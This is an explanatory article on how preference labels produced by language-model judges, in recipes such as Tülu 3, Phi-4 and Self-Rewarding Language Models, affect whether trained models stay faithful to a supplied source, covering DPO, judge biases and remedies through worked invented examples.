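# Preference labels made by language models, and how well they keep answers faithful to a source document

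## Preference labels, preference training and faithfulness to a source

A preference label shows which of two answers to the same prompt is better. Developers use these labels to train language models, the programs behind chatbots, which generate text by assigning a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of one). The two answers and their label form a preference pair, in which one answer is chosen and the other rejected. Training on many pairs is meant to make answers like the chosen ones more probable relative to answers like the rejected ones. People supplied the labels at first, but language models now supply them in most popular public datasets. It is not obvious that labels made by models suit grounded generation, where the output (such as a summary or an answer drawn from retrieved passages) must be based on a supplied text.

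An invented example shows the difficulty. An observatory posts this notice:

> The observatory opens to visitors on Friday evenings in October. The October tour covers Saturn.

A visitor gives a language model the notice and asks when the observatory opens and what the tour covers. A plain answer is "It opens on Friday evenings in October, and the tour covers Saturn." A fuller answer adds "Saturn is the second-largest planet in the Solar System," which is true but not in the notice. Someone comparing the two might well choose the fuller answer because it is more informative, but would have to reject it if answers must keep to the notice.

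### From human labels to model labels

Preference training usually comes after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to reproduce given answers. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard procedure, in which the fine-tuned model produces two answers to each prompt and human labellers pick the one they prefer.

Labellers often record how strongly they prefer one answer to another. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes five-point scales that run from a strong preference for one answer, through a tie, to a strong preference for the other, and eight-point scales that don't allow a tie. Developers commonly reduce these grades to a binary signal before training, so a slight preference for the fuller answer produces the same label as a strong one.

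Much of the move to model labels is due to price. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human preference label costs a dollar or more, and sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while a label from a model such as GPT-4o costs less than a cent. The labelling model, or judge, either scores each answer separately or compares two answers and returns a preference. *FairJudge* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) calls these modes pointwise and pairwise. Pointwise scores still have to be turned into pairs of a chosen and a rejected answer. UltraFeedback, the first prominent dataset of model-made preferences, took the highest-scoring answer to each prompt as chosen and drew the rejected one at random from the rest.

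Yang and colleagues show cases in which a model judge's verdict flips when the two answers swap places, and others in which the same judge contradicts itself between the two modes. Length and formatting also affect the verdict. Lambert's rule of thumb is that model labels have less noise than human labels but more bias. This matters for training because random errors partly cancel out over thousands of pairs, while a consistent preference for longer answers does not.

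Developers can assign some labels based on how the two texts were produced, without judging the texts. Lambert gives the example of a prompt with a constraint, such as a poem in which every sentence must start with the letter g. A developer runs the prompt once with the constraint and once without it, and marks the result with the constraint as chosen.

### The Bradley-Terry model and the DPO loss

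To learn from labels, a training method needs some account of how they come about. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which treats a label as a noisy reading of a hidden score. For a prompt $x$ and answers $y_1$ and $y_2$, the probability that a labeller prefers $y_1$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the hidden score, or reward, of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\succ$ means "preferred to". The logistic function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, turns any number into a probability. If the two rewards are 2 and 1, the first answer is preferred with probability $\sigma(1)$, about 0.73. Rewards of 102 and 101 give the same probability, because only the difference between the rewards matters.

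The older way to use this formula has two stages. Developers first train a reward model, which gives each answer a single score, to score chosen answers higher than rejected ones. They then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce answers that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from a reference model, normally the fine-tuned model that training started from.

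Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from a known result: for any reward $r$, the model that best balances reward against the penalty has the form

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to answer $y$, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the same quantity for the reference model, $\beta$ is a positive number that sets the strength of the penalty, and $Z(x)$ is whatever factor makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. The factor $Z(x)$ is expensive to estimate, because it sums over every possible answer. But it depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels as soon as one reward is subtracted from another, and Bradley-Terry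 needs only the difference. What remains is a loss that training can lower directly:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The symbol $\pi_\theta$ stands for the model being trained, and $\theta$ for its adjustable parameters. The chosen answer is $y_w$ (the winner), the rejected one is $y_l$ (the loser), and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all pairs in the dataset.

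Suppose a labeller marks the plain answer about the observatory as chosen. After some training, the natural logarithms of the two answers' probabilities might be these (invented) numbers:

| Answer | Model in training | Reference model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain (chosen) | −18 | −20 | +2 |
| Fuller (rejected) | −35 | −32 | −3 |

With $\beta = 0.1$, the expression inside $\sigma$ is $0.1 \times (2 - (-3)) = 0.5$. Since $\sigma(0.5)$ is about 0.622, the loss for the pair is $-\log 0.622$, or 0.474. Before training, both changes were zero and the loss was $-\log 0.5$, or 0.693, so the model has moved in the direction of the label. Reversing the label, with everything else unchanged, makes the expression −0.5 and raises the loss to 0.974. The next update also grows, because DPO weights each pair by how wrongly the model currently orders it, and reversing the label raises that weight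 from 0.378 to 0.622.

The loss can be low even when the chosen answer has become less probable. If the plain answer had fallen from −20 to −22 and the fuller one from −32 to −39, the gap between the changes would still be 5 and the loss still 0.474. Lambert reports that DPO tends to lower both probabilities, the rejected one by more, and that researchers suspect the lost probability goes to answers outside the training data. So even a correct label does not guarantee that the model will produce the faithful answer more often.

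### Unintended features

The label affects the DPO loss only by determining which answer is $y_w$ and which is $y_l$. The loss doesn't include the labeller's reason for the choice or how strong the preference was. Learning any property that tends to separate chosen from rejected answers will therefore lower the loss, whether or not anybody wanted the model to learn it.

Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, make this exact for a simplified model whose implicit reward is a weighted sum of an answer's features. They divide the features into core ones, on which the preference really depends, and spurious ones, which merely accompany it. Writing $\Delta\phi_c$ and $\Delta\phi_s$ for the differences in core and spurious features between the chosen and the rejected answer, and $\tilde\theta_c$ and $\tilde\theta_s$ for the weights the model has learned relative to the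 reference, the quantity inside $\sigma$ becomes

$$\beta\left(\tilde\theta_c^{\top}\Delta\phi_c + \tilde\theta_s^{\top}\Delta\phi_s\right)$$

The loss depends only on the sum of the core and spurious parts, so training can lower the loss through either one. Training can put weight on spurious features for two reasons. Chosen answers may have more of a spurious feature on average, as when they are usually longer, or differences in spurious features may correlate with differences in core features and so help predict which answer is chosen. Both are properties of the distribution the pairs come from, so collecting more pairs of the same kind does not help. It does help to add ties, which are pairs with the same core content but different spurious features, in which each answer wins half the time.

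How strongly one feature can predict the label is easy to calculate when the chosen answers all come from one model and the rejected answers all come from another. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, derive the accuracy of a classifier that uses a single yes-or-no feature $f$ and nothing else:

$$\mathrm{Acc}_f = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lvert p_c - p_r \rvert$$

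where $p_c$ and $p_r$ are the shares of the two models' answers that have the feature. They have formatting and length in mind, but the arithmetic works for any feature, including "adds a fact that is not in the source". If the model behind the chosen answers does this 60% of the time and the other model 20% of the time, the feature alone identifies the chosen answer in 70% of pairs. DPO will then tend to teach the habit, though no labeller ever asked for it.

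An average over the whole dataset can hide the problem. Curci and colleagues point out that gaps of opposite sign in different kinds of prompt may cancel out, while each remains fully usable within its own kind of prompt. A dataset could show no overall preference for added facts and still reward them in every summary.

Which features count as core depends on the task. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026), which is about updating a model's knowledge, treats facts as core and style as spurious. That division is too coarse for grounded generation, because the sentence about Saturn is factually correct but still does not belong in the answer.

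### Faithfulness and factuality

An answer is faithful if the source document supports everything in it. For summaries, *Averaging Bias* (2026) uses a strict working definition that requires the source to directly support or trivially entail every factual claim in a sentence. The definition allows paraphrase but not unsupported inference, and it counts doubtful cases as unfaithful.

Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, give formal definitions. Let $D$ be the source document, $E$ knowledge of the outside world, and $s$ a sentence of the answer; $D \models s$ means that $s$ follows logically from $D$. Merging their two grades of support into one, and leaving out sentences that are ambiguous or state no fact, the classes look like this for the observatory notice:

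| Class | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | $D \models s$ | The observatory opens on Friday evenings in October. |
| Contradicting | $D \models \neg s$ | The observatory admits no visitors in October. |
| Fabricated | $s$ follows neither from $D$ nor from $D$ and $E$ together, and $D$ does not contradict it | Entry is free. |
| Out-Dependent | $s$ follows from $D$ and $E$ together, but not from $D$ alone | Saturn is the second-largest planet in the Solar System. |

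The extra sentence in the fuller answer is Out-Dependent, a class Ding and colleagues created because annotators disagree about how much outside knowledge an answer may use. In one of their real cases, a news story says the golfer Jack Nicklaus became the youngest person "to wear a green jacket", and a model summarised this as winning the Masters Tournament. A golf fan would say the article fully supports that summary, while other readers would find no support for it. Across 2,044 sentences from model-written summaries, about 9% on average were Out-Dependent. Outright hallucination was rarer in strong models, at about 6% of sentences for GPT-5.

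Factuality is different from faithfulness. An answer is factual if its claims are true of the world, whatever the source contains. Answers that lack one property often lack the other. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a summary stating that the US drug regulator rejected the first Ebola vaccine, when the source article reported that the regulator approved it in 2019. But the two properties can also conflict. In *FaithBench*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) imagine a passage that says water has a smell. A summary that repeats this error is faithful but false, while the statement that water is odorless is factual but unfaithful. No preference label can reward both properties on such a pair, so whoever designs the labels has to decide which property takes priority.

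Some evaluators are explicitly told to favor the source over real-world plausibility. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026), which studies turning structured data into text, instructs its judge to treat the input as the only source of truth and not to penalize implausible content, even when the input makes no sense in the real world.

Whether true additions count as hallucinations can change how models rank. Bao and colleagues class such an addition as "benign" if a reader would accept or welcome it. Among ten models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the fourth-lowest rate of summaries with unwanted hallucinations, at 49%. When questionable and benign additions also counted, its rate rose to 84% and it tied for seventh. (The rates are high because the benchmark kept mainly summaries on which automatic detectors disagreed.) Human experts also found these borderline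 classes hard. Their agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.75 for clearly consistent against clearly unwanted content, but fell to 0.58 when "questionable" was a separate class.

### Completeness and refusal

An answer can be faithful to a source while covering little of it. Many automatic measures split an answer into claims and report precision, the share of claims that the source supports. The plain answer's precision is 2/2, and the fuller one's is 2/3. "The tour covers Saturn" also has perfect precision but answers only half the question. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (2026) argues against using precision as the sole measure because it rewards abstention. The paper uses tasks from motor racing and weather, where a complete list of the relevant facts exists, and finds that the ranking of models inverts when the measure also requires coverage.

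The objection is sound, but it does not require a broader definition of faithfulness. *MAM-AI* (2026), which describes a medical question-answering system for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, counts contradictions and unsupported additions as unfaithful. It treats omissions and refusals as unhelpful but not unfaithful, because they invent nothing. This distinction is also useful for preference labels, because a label that records only which answer is better does not show whether the rejected answer invented something or left something out.

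A model should refuse to answer when the source lacks the answer. Suppose the visitor asks the price of a ticket, which the notice doesn't give. "Entry is free" would be unsupported even if it happened to be true. The faithful response is to say that the notice gives no price, which also helps the visitor, who then knows to ask elsewhere. Refusing to give the opening day, which the notice does state, would be harmless but useless. A labeller therefore has to check the source to mark a refusal as chosen for the price question and rejected for the opening-day question. If the labels always favour a substantive answer, the model learns to guess when the source doesn't contain one.

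### Three ways of labelling the invented pair

The preference data for the open model Tülu 3 came from a language model judge. Such a judge would receive the notice, the question and both answers, and its choice would depend heavily on whether it was told to assess helpfulness in general or how well the notice supports each answer.

In self-rewarding training, the model being trained writes both answers and scores them under a grading prompt. It then learns from the pair, with the higher-scoring answer labeled as chosen. Any bias toward facts that are not in the source could therefore affect both the answers and their scores.

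The developers of the open model Olmo 3 labeled part of their data by strength ranking, which marks the stronger model's answer as chosen without using the text of the notice or the answers. If the stronger model wrote the sentence about Saturn, this method would mark the answer containing that sentence as chosen.

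## Labels from a stronger model acting as judge: the Tülu 3 recipe

Tülu 3 is a family of language models that the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research organisation, released in 2024 together with its training data, code and recipes. The models start from Meta's Llama 3.1 and go through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer. For the DPO stage the developers took their preference labels from GPT-4o, a stronger model made by OpenAI. The data for the 8-billion-parameter version came about as follows:

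1. The developers gathered about 271,000 prompts.
2. Several models answered each prompt. They included models far stronger than the one in training, such as Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct.
3. GPT-4o rated every answer from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness.
4. The developers averaged the four ratings. The answer with the highest average became the chosen one, and an answer with a lower average became the rejected one.
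5. DPO on these pairs turned the fine-tuned model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, into Tülu-3-8B-DPO.

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison et al., 2025) estimates that GPT-4o's ratings cost about $10,000, or 3.7 cents per prompt, and replaces GPT-4o with a cheaper rule. At Lambert's price of a dollar or more per label, human labels for the same number of pairs would have cost at least $271,000.

Geng and colleagues also point out that the recipe needs stronger models both to write the answers and to rate them. This makes it hard to infer the quality of the labels from benchmark scores after training, because a gain may come as much from the 70-billion-parameter models that wrote the answers as from GPT-4o's choice among them.

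### From four ratings to one label

Averaging lets a high rating on one criterion make up for a low rating on another. Suppose GPT-4o gave the two answers about the observatory these (invented) ratings:

| Criterion | Plain answer | Fuller answer |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 3 | 5 |
| Instruction following | 5 | 5 |
| Honesty | 5 | 5 |
| Truthfulness | 5 | 4 |
| Average | 4.5 | 4.75 |

The fuller answer becomes the chosen one, although GPT-4o took a point off its truthfulness rating for the sentence about Saturn. Truthfulness is only a quarter of the average, so GPT-4o would have to lower that rating to 2 for the plain answer to win. It might well take nothing off, since the sentence is true.

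Developers still use model judges to build training data, and some combine the ratings more strictly. *LLM-jp-4* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of Japanese models of that name. The developers had the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b rate answers from 1 to 5 on accuracy, fluency, detail, relevance and overall quality, and kept only answers that scored 5 on all five. They used the ratings to select answers for SFT, not to make preference pairs, but the same rule could pick the chosen answers for pairs. The fuller answer would then be excluded if it lost even one point for accuracy. The plain answer could also fail, since a judge may well give its two short clauses less than 5 for detail.

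The rule is less strict in practice than it sounds. One of the sources for LLM-jp-4 supplied 99,532 prompts, and between 76,207 and 85,033 of the resulting answers passed all the filters, depending on how much reasoning the developers requested. A judge that gives most answers top marks on every criterion can remove bad answers, but its scores give little information about which of two good answers is better.

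Liu and colleagues chose gpt-oss-120b partly for legal reasons. They use only models with open-source licences to build training data, and they rule out OpenAI's proprietary GPT models because OpenAI's terms restrict using outputs to develop competing models. They apply the same rule to other people's datasets, which would exclude preference data labelled by GPT-4o.

### Comparing two answers in one prompt

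In 2024 Microsoft used GPT-4o as a pairwise judge for Phi-4, a model with 14 billion parameters. GPT-4o compared answers from GPT-4 Turbo, Phi-4 and itself.

GPT-4o, the judge, had to decide which reply was better and fill in a form. It first had to list all the problems with each reply and try to classify each problem as a failure to understand the relevant material, a logical error, a factual error or a matter of style. It then had to discuss the main differences between the replies and rate each reply from 1 to 5 for accuracy, style and level of detail. The model therefore generated the ratings with the listed problems already in its context.

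For grounded generation, it matters that the prompt instructed GPT-4o not to penalise a reply for being too detailed or too concise if the question did not ask for a specific level of detail. The visitor to the observatory did not ask for one, so GPT-4o could mark the fuller answer down for its sentence about Saturn only by treating that sentence as a misunderstanding of the notice. The prompt does not say that a reply must keep to a supplied text.

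Comparing answers can take more judgments than scoring them separately. Four answers to a prompt need four separate ratings, but they form six pairs, so judging each pair in both orders takes twelve comparisons. However, a comparison can show which of two answers is better when both would get the same score. Separate scoring has no order effect as long as the judge sees each answer in its own prompt.

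Microsoft also reported what the judge's labels added to training. Phi-4 went through two rounds of DPO, and only the second used the judge. For the first, the developers looked for single tokens that sharply raised or lowered the chance of a correct final answer, and checked correctness against known solutions. They tested the model with each round alone and with both. (Both rounds also included a small amount of data on hallucination and safety.)

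| Test | After SFT | Correctness pairs only | Judge pairs only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard (open-ended requests, graded by a GPT-4 judge) | 56.7 | 66.5 | 69.8 | 75.4 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 47.3 | 53.6 | 52.4 | 56.1 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 77.1 | 80.5 | 77.6 | 80.4 |
| DROP (questions about a supplied passage) | 82.8 | 86.1 | 71.8 | 75.5 |

The judge's labels helped most on Arena-Hard, where another GPT-4 model grades the answers. On DROP, the only one of these tests whose answers must come from a supplied text, the score fell by 11 points with the judge's pairs alone and rose by 3.3 with the correctness pairs alone. The developers thought Phi-4's DROP score was misleading because of the evaluation software they used, and a change in how the model words its answers could lower such a score without any loss of understanding. The result is little more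 than a reason to test judge-labelled training separately on grounded tasks.

### Order and length

*Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) is the largest recent measurement of judge errors. It compares the verdicts of 50 open-weight judges with human labels on eight sets of answer pairs. The sets cover general chat, safety and reasoning, but not answers based on a supplied source. Random guessing would be right half the time. To check for length effects, Mukherjee and Sitaram also trained a classifier using only the lengths of the two answers. The table gives the averages over all 50 judges for five of the eight sets. The last column shows results for a remedy that uses the judge's internal activations, described below.

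| Answer pairs | Length alone | Judge's verdict | Both orders averaged | Reading activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 0.96 | 0.620 | 0.684 | 0.840 |
| LLMBar (adversarial part) | 0.80 | 0.483 | 0.456 | 0.758 |
| MT-Bench | 0.62 | 0.626 | 0.697 | 0.739 |
| JudgeBench | 0.52 | 0.516 | 0.545 | 0.540 |
| HH-RLHF | 0.49 | 0.551 | 0.582 | 0.563 |
| Mean of all eight | 0.66 | 0.577 | 0.625 | 0.694 |

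These figures are low partly because the models in the study range from 0.36 billion to 405 billion parameters, and a developer would be unlikely to choose the smallest to label training data. The human labels are also noisy, with people agreeing with one another on only 64.6% of the MT-Bench pairs. The figures are therefore better evidence of the kinds of error and how much the remedies help than of how GPT-4o would score.

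The usual remedy for order effects is to run the judge twice, swapping the order of the answers the second time, and average the two results. This raised mean accuracy from 0.577 to 0.625 and helped on seven of the eight sets. It requires one extra call per pair and no human labels.

On LLMBar, averaging lowered accuracy from 48.3% to 45.6%. In the benchmark's adversarial part, the answer that looks better on the surface is deliberately the worse one. The better answer is shorter in most pairs, and always picking the shorter one is right 79.9% of the time. The judges' order errors had partly masked their preference for longer answers, so accuracy fell when averaging removed those errors. On this set, 72% of the judges did worse than chance, although the median judge was right 89% of the time on its easy part.

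Nvidia used a stricter version of the same remedy in 2024 for its model Nemotron-4, keeping a pair only if the judge picked the same winner in both orders. This doesn't correct a bias toward longer answers, because swapping the order doesn't change which answer is longer, so a judge with that bias can pick the same wrong winner both times.

Mukherjee and Sitaram also looked for the source of these errors inside the judges. Switching off a few attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) reduced the order bias by 33 to 54%, compared with about 3% for randomly chosen heads. They also found a direction in the judges' internal activations that carries the length bias. Removing that direction changed the bias from 0.41 to −0.11, a slight preference for shorter answers, but did not change the judges' agreement with human labels.

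Telling the judge to ignore length and order helps somewhat. In a smaller comparison with six judges and four sets of pairs, the plain verdict was right 56.8% of the time, compared with 60.0% when averaging the verdicts from both orders of each pair and 61.7% with the instruction.

A length bias matters for grounded generation because adding information from outside the source makes an answer longer. A judge that favours longer answers whatever they contain would give the longer answer about the observatory an advantage, whether or not the notice supports it.

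### Style and wrong facts

Some of the best-known results on style are from 2024 and concern judges that developers have since replaced. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) used Arena-Hard-Auto, an automatic benchmark in which a judge compares a model's answers with those of a fixed GPT-4 model. They changed the prompt to ask the judge for a verdict on each of five criteria as well as an overall verdict, then checked how closely each criterion followed the overall score across a set of models. With four judges, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the average correlations (where 1 is a perfect match) were 0.999 for style, 0.963 for completeness, 0.881 for correctness, 0.727 for safety and 0.114 for conciseness.

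Correlations of this kind can't show what determines the verdict, because a model with a better style may also be more correct. So Feuer and colleagues also edited the best-scoring model's answers and had GPT-4o mini judge them again. The model's score fell by 13% when they changed one important fact in every answer, for instance turning "always" into "never". It fell by 96% when they rewrote the answers in an irritating, sarcastic tone, and by 63% when they compressed the answers as far as possible, with an instruction to keep every factual claim.

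The edits differ in size. One wrong fact in a long answer changes a few words, while sarcasm affects every sentence, so the percentages don't show that a judge gives tone seven times as much weight as truth. The result for compressed answers is harder to discount, because those answers were supposed to make the same claims in fewer words, yet the judge marked them down far more than answers with a false claim. Training on such labels would make a model less likely to give short answers that contain only what is in the source.

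In the same study, model rankings from Arena-Hard's judge had a correlation of 0.81 with rankings from human votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous models. The correlation was only 0.51 and 0.40 with rankings from two collections of tests that have known right answers. A judge can therefore match human preferences well without reliably identifying correct answers. It can also favor fuller answers because people do, and comparing its rankings with human votes would not reveal this.

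Developers sometimes use several judges to reduce such errors, which works when the errors differ from judge to judge. But in the 2024 experiment, all four judges' overall verdicts tracked style almost perfectly, so a vote among them would have kept that bias. Newer evidence suggests that judges share a length bias too. Mukherjee and Sitaram found that a length direction taken from one judge also shifts another's scores. On the two sets where length mattered most, they also found that taking the majority of five verdicts from a single judge was much less accurate than reading its activations.

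### Judges that rate their own answers

Earlier work also found that judges tend to prefer their own answers. Mukherjee and Sitaram list this among the known biases, although their experiments focus on order and length. The bias could affect common recipes in which the judge rates its own answers. For Phi-4, GPT-4o compared its own answers with those of a model in training. For LLM-jp-4, gpt-oss-120b generated the reasoning and most of the final answers that it later rated.

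A judge's bias toward its own answers is hard to distinguish from real quality, because the judge is usually also one of the strongest models writing answers. If GPT-4o is the judge and its answers win most comparisons against Phi-4's, they may be better, or GPT-4o may simply favour its own phrasing. The labels would look the same. In the second case, DPO would train the smaller model to copy GPT-4o's habits, including any habit of adding background that a source doesn't contain. Swapping the order of the answers doesn't reduce this bias, but using a judge from a different model family than the models writing the answers removes its most direct form.

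### Trained judges

A developer can also train a model to score answers instead of prompting a general one. While building Nemotron-4, Nvidia started with a prompted judge, then switched to a reward model trained on 10,000 human-annotated examples, with separate scores for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The separate verbosity score was meant to keep the model from rating answers as more helpful just because they were longer. On the hard chat pairs of RewardBench, a test for reward models and judges, the reward model picked the better answer 87% of the time and the prompted judge 54%.

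This comparison overstates the general advantage of reward models. In Nvidia's table, GPT-4o scored about 0.70 on the same hard pairs and a GPT-4 model from April 2024 scored about 0.75, so part of the gap came from the choice of judge. The test is also from 2024, and both kinds of labeller have changed since.

Results from 2026 show that retraining a judge can raise or lower its accuracy. Mukherjee and Sitaram retrained all the weights of a 24-billion-parameter judge on 3,349 human labels, using a standard recipe they had not tuned. Its accuracy on new pairs fell from 0.700 to 0.659, mainly because it became much worse on a set of safety questions. Without that set, accuracy rose from 0.690 to 0.715. In another comparison, they used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, and mean accuracy rose from 0.550 to 0.724.

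### Reading the preference from a judge's activations

The remedy in the last column of the table leaves the judge unchanged but replaces its verdict with a prediction based on its activations, the numbers a network computes between its input and its output. Mukherjee and Sitaram ran each judge on a pair in both orders and averaged the activations from the two runs. They then trained a probe, a very small classifier with 41 adjustable parameters, to predict the human label from the averages. If the probe predicts the human label better than the verdict does, the judge's activations contained information about the better answer that its output did not show.

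Over all eight sets the probe reached 0.694, compared with 0.625 for verdicts averaged over both orders. A larger probe that read the activations more directly reached 0.721. The gain was large on LLMBar and RewardBench 2, where length alone predicts the human label well, but on JudgeBench and HH-RLHF the probe did slightly worse than averaging the two orders. The gain over the plain verdict tended to be larger on sets where the length-only classifier was more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.90. As a rule of thumb, the method was worthwhile where length alone was right at least 75% of the time.

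The probe may therefore have learned only that shorter answers win on LLMBar. To test this, the researchers removed the influence of length, order, formatting and other surface features before training the probe. Its accuracy on LLMBar fell from 0.758 to 0.610, while a probe trained on shuffled labels scored 0.500. So more than half of its advantage over chance came from surface features, and the rest from something else in the activations. When judges scored one answer at a time, so that neither order nor relative length could affect the result, the probe did no better than the judge's own score.

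The probe also needs human labels for the kind of data it will be used on, which brings back some of the cost that model labels were meant to avoid. A probe trained on other judges and applied to a new one gained 0.08 on LLMBar but lost a little on JudgeBench and RewardBench 2. The method also requires access to the judge's activations, so a developer could use it with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights are public, but not with GPT-4o as the Tülu 3 developers used it.

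Mukherjee and Sitaram then used the probe to label preference pairs and trained small models on them with DPO. They compared the probe's labels with the judge's verdicts and human labels for the same pairs. On LLMBar, a model with 1.5 billion parameters ordered 46.3% of the test pairs correctly after training on the verdicts, 78.7% with the probe's labels and 82.5% with human labels. On RewardBench 2, where the verdicts were already good, the same three figures for one of the judges were 90.6%, 93.1% and 96.0%. The LLMBar result is limited evidence that the probe's labels are almost as good as human ones, because the test had only 80 pairs, drawn from a benchmark where the shorter answer is usually better. A model that had learned only to favour shorter answers would score about 80% on it.

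## Labels from the model being trained: Self-Rewarding Language Models

The Tülu 3 developers took their labels from a stronger model. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (January 2024), Yuan, Pang and colleagues instead had the model in training label its own answers. They argued that a fixed judge or reward model holds training back because it doesn't improve along with the language model. If the same model answers and judges, a round of training might improve both skills and so give the next round better labels. Their experiments used Llama 2 70B, a Meta model from 2023, so the scores are now of historical interest, but later work still uses the method as a baseline.

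### The loop

Yuan and colleagues started with human data. They fine-tuned the model on 3,200 prompts and highly ranked answers from Open Assistant, a public collection of human-written conversations, together with 1,630 examples of judging. Open Assistant ranks several answers to the same prompt but contains no written verdicts. The researchers therefore had a fine-tuned model write verdicts with scores, and kept those that put the answers in the same order as the human ranking. SFT on both sets produced the first model, M1. Each later round went as follows:

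1. A separate model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, wrote new prompts in the style of the human ones.
2. The current model wrote four answers to each prompt.
3. The same model scored every answer out of five, three times over, and the researchers averaged the three scores.
4. The answer with the highest average became the chosen one and the answer with the lowest became the rejected one. If the two averages were equal, the researchers dropped the pair.
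5. DPO on the remaining pairs produced the next model.

M1 labelled 3,964 pairs, which produced M2, and M2 labelled 6,942 pairs, which produced M3.

The scoring prompt gives an answer up to five points, adding one each for being relevant, covering a substantial part of the question, answering the basics usefully, being comprehensive and well organised, and being expertly tailored to the question "without extraneous information". Before any training as a judge, the fine-tuned model ordered 65.1% of answer pairs as humans had when it used this prompt, but only 26.6% when it used an older prompt that described five grades of quality.

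None of the five points depends on whether a source supports the answer. The prompt even tells the judge to use knowledge from web search, which the model could not do. True background information might cost an answer the fifth point as extraneous, or help to earn it as a sign of expertise. (Some later methods have a model score its own answers for faithfulness instead.)

### One round with invented scores

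Suppose a prompt contains the observatory's notice and asks when the observatory opens and what the tour covers. The model writes four answers and scores them:

| Answer | Three scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| It opens on Friday evenings in October, and the tour covers Saturn. | 4, 5, 4 | 4.33 |
| The same, plus "Saturn is the second-largest planet in the Solar System." | 5, 4, 4 | 4.33 |
| It opens every evening in October, and the tour covers Saturn. | 4, 4, 3 | 3.67 |
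| The tour covers Saturn. | 3, 3, 2 | 2.67 |

The last answer becomes the rejected one. Two answers tie for the highest score, and Yuan and colleagues give no rule for choosing between them. A program that takes the first one it finds would choose by the order in which the model wrote them. Pairing either one with the rejected answer teaches the model to answer the whole question, but choosing the fuller answer also teaches it to add facts from outside the source.

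The third answer contradicts the notice, but its score is in the middle, so it isn't used for training. The rejected answer is incomplete but entirely faithful. Training on this pair therefore can't teach the model to avoid contradictions, however the tie is broken.

If all four answers had averaged 4, the prompt would have produced no pair. Scoring each answer three times makes such a tie less likely, because the average of three whole-number scores from 0 to 5 can take 16 values, compared with six for a single score.

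### Results for answering and judging

Yuan and colleagues tested the model's answers with AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with those of GPT-4 Turbo, and MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 grades answers out of ten. They tested its judging against human rankings from Open Assistant that they had kept out of training.

| Measure | M1 | M2 | M3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
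| MT-Bench grade | 6.78 | 7.01 | 7.25 |
| Average answer length (M1 = 1) | 1 | 1.42 | 2.34 |
| Answer pairs ordered as humans ordered them | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Prompts with all answers in the human order | 13.1% | 14.3% | 14.3% |

In direct comparisons on 256 prompts, GPT-4 preferred M2 to M1 on 55.5% and M1 to M2 on 11.7%. M3 beat M2 by 47.7% to 12.5%. The researchers' own blind comparisons on 50 prompts also favored the later models. But answers more than doubled in length over the two rounds, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain some of the improvement.

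The model's judging improved much less, and most of that improvement came before the self-rewarding loop began. After SFT on answers alone, its agreement with human rankings was 65.1%, and adding the judging examples raised this to 78.7%. Two rounds of self-rewarding then added three points. The researchers had used human rankings to select the judging examples, so most of the judge's skill came from people. When they left those examples out, the model often ignored the scoring format or gave nearly every answer a 4. The two rounds then produced only 541 and 429 pairs, and the models trained on them did far worse than M2 and M3.

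The rejected answers were necessary for the improvement. Yuan and colleagues also tried SFT on 11,254 answers that had scored a perfect 5, without any rejected answers, and the resulting model was no better than the one they started from.

Self-Rewarding Language Models does not measure faithfulness. Its closest results are for MT-Bench's small set of extraction questions, which ask for information from a supplied text. GPT-4 graded the answers, and the average grade rose from 7.20 for M1 to 7.80 for M3. Accuracy on Natural Questions, which tests factual knowledge, fell from 35.5% to 31.9%.

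### Lost labels and wrong labels

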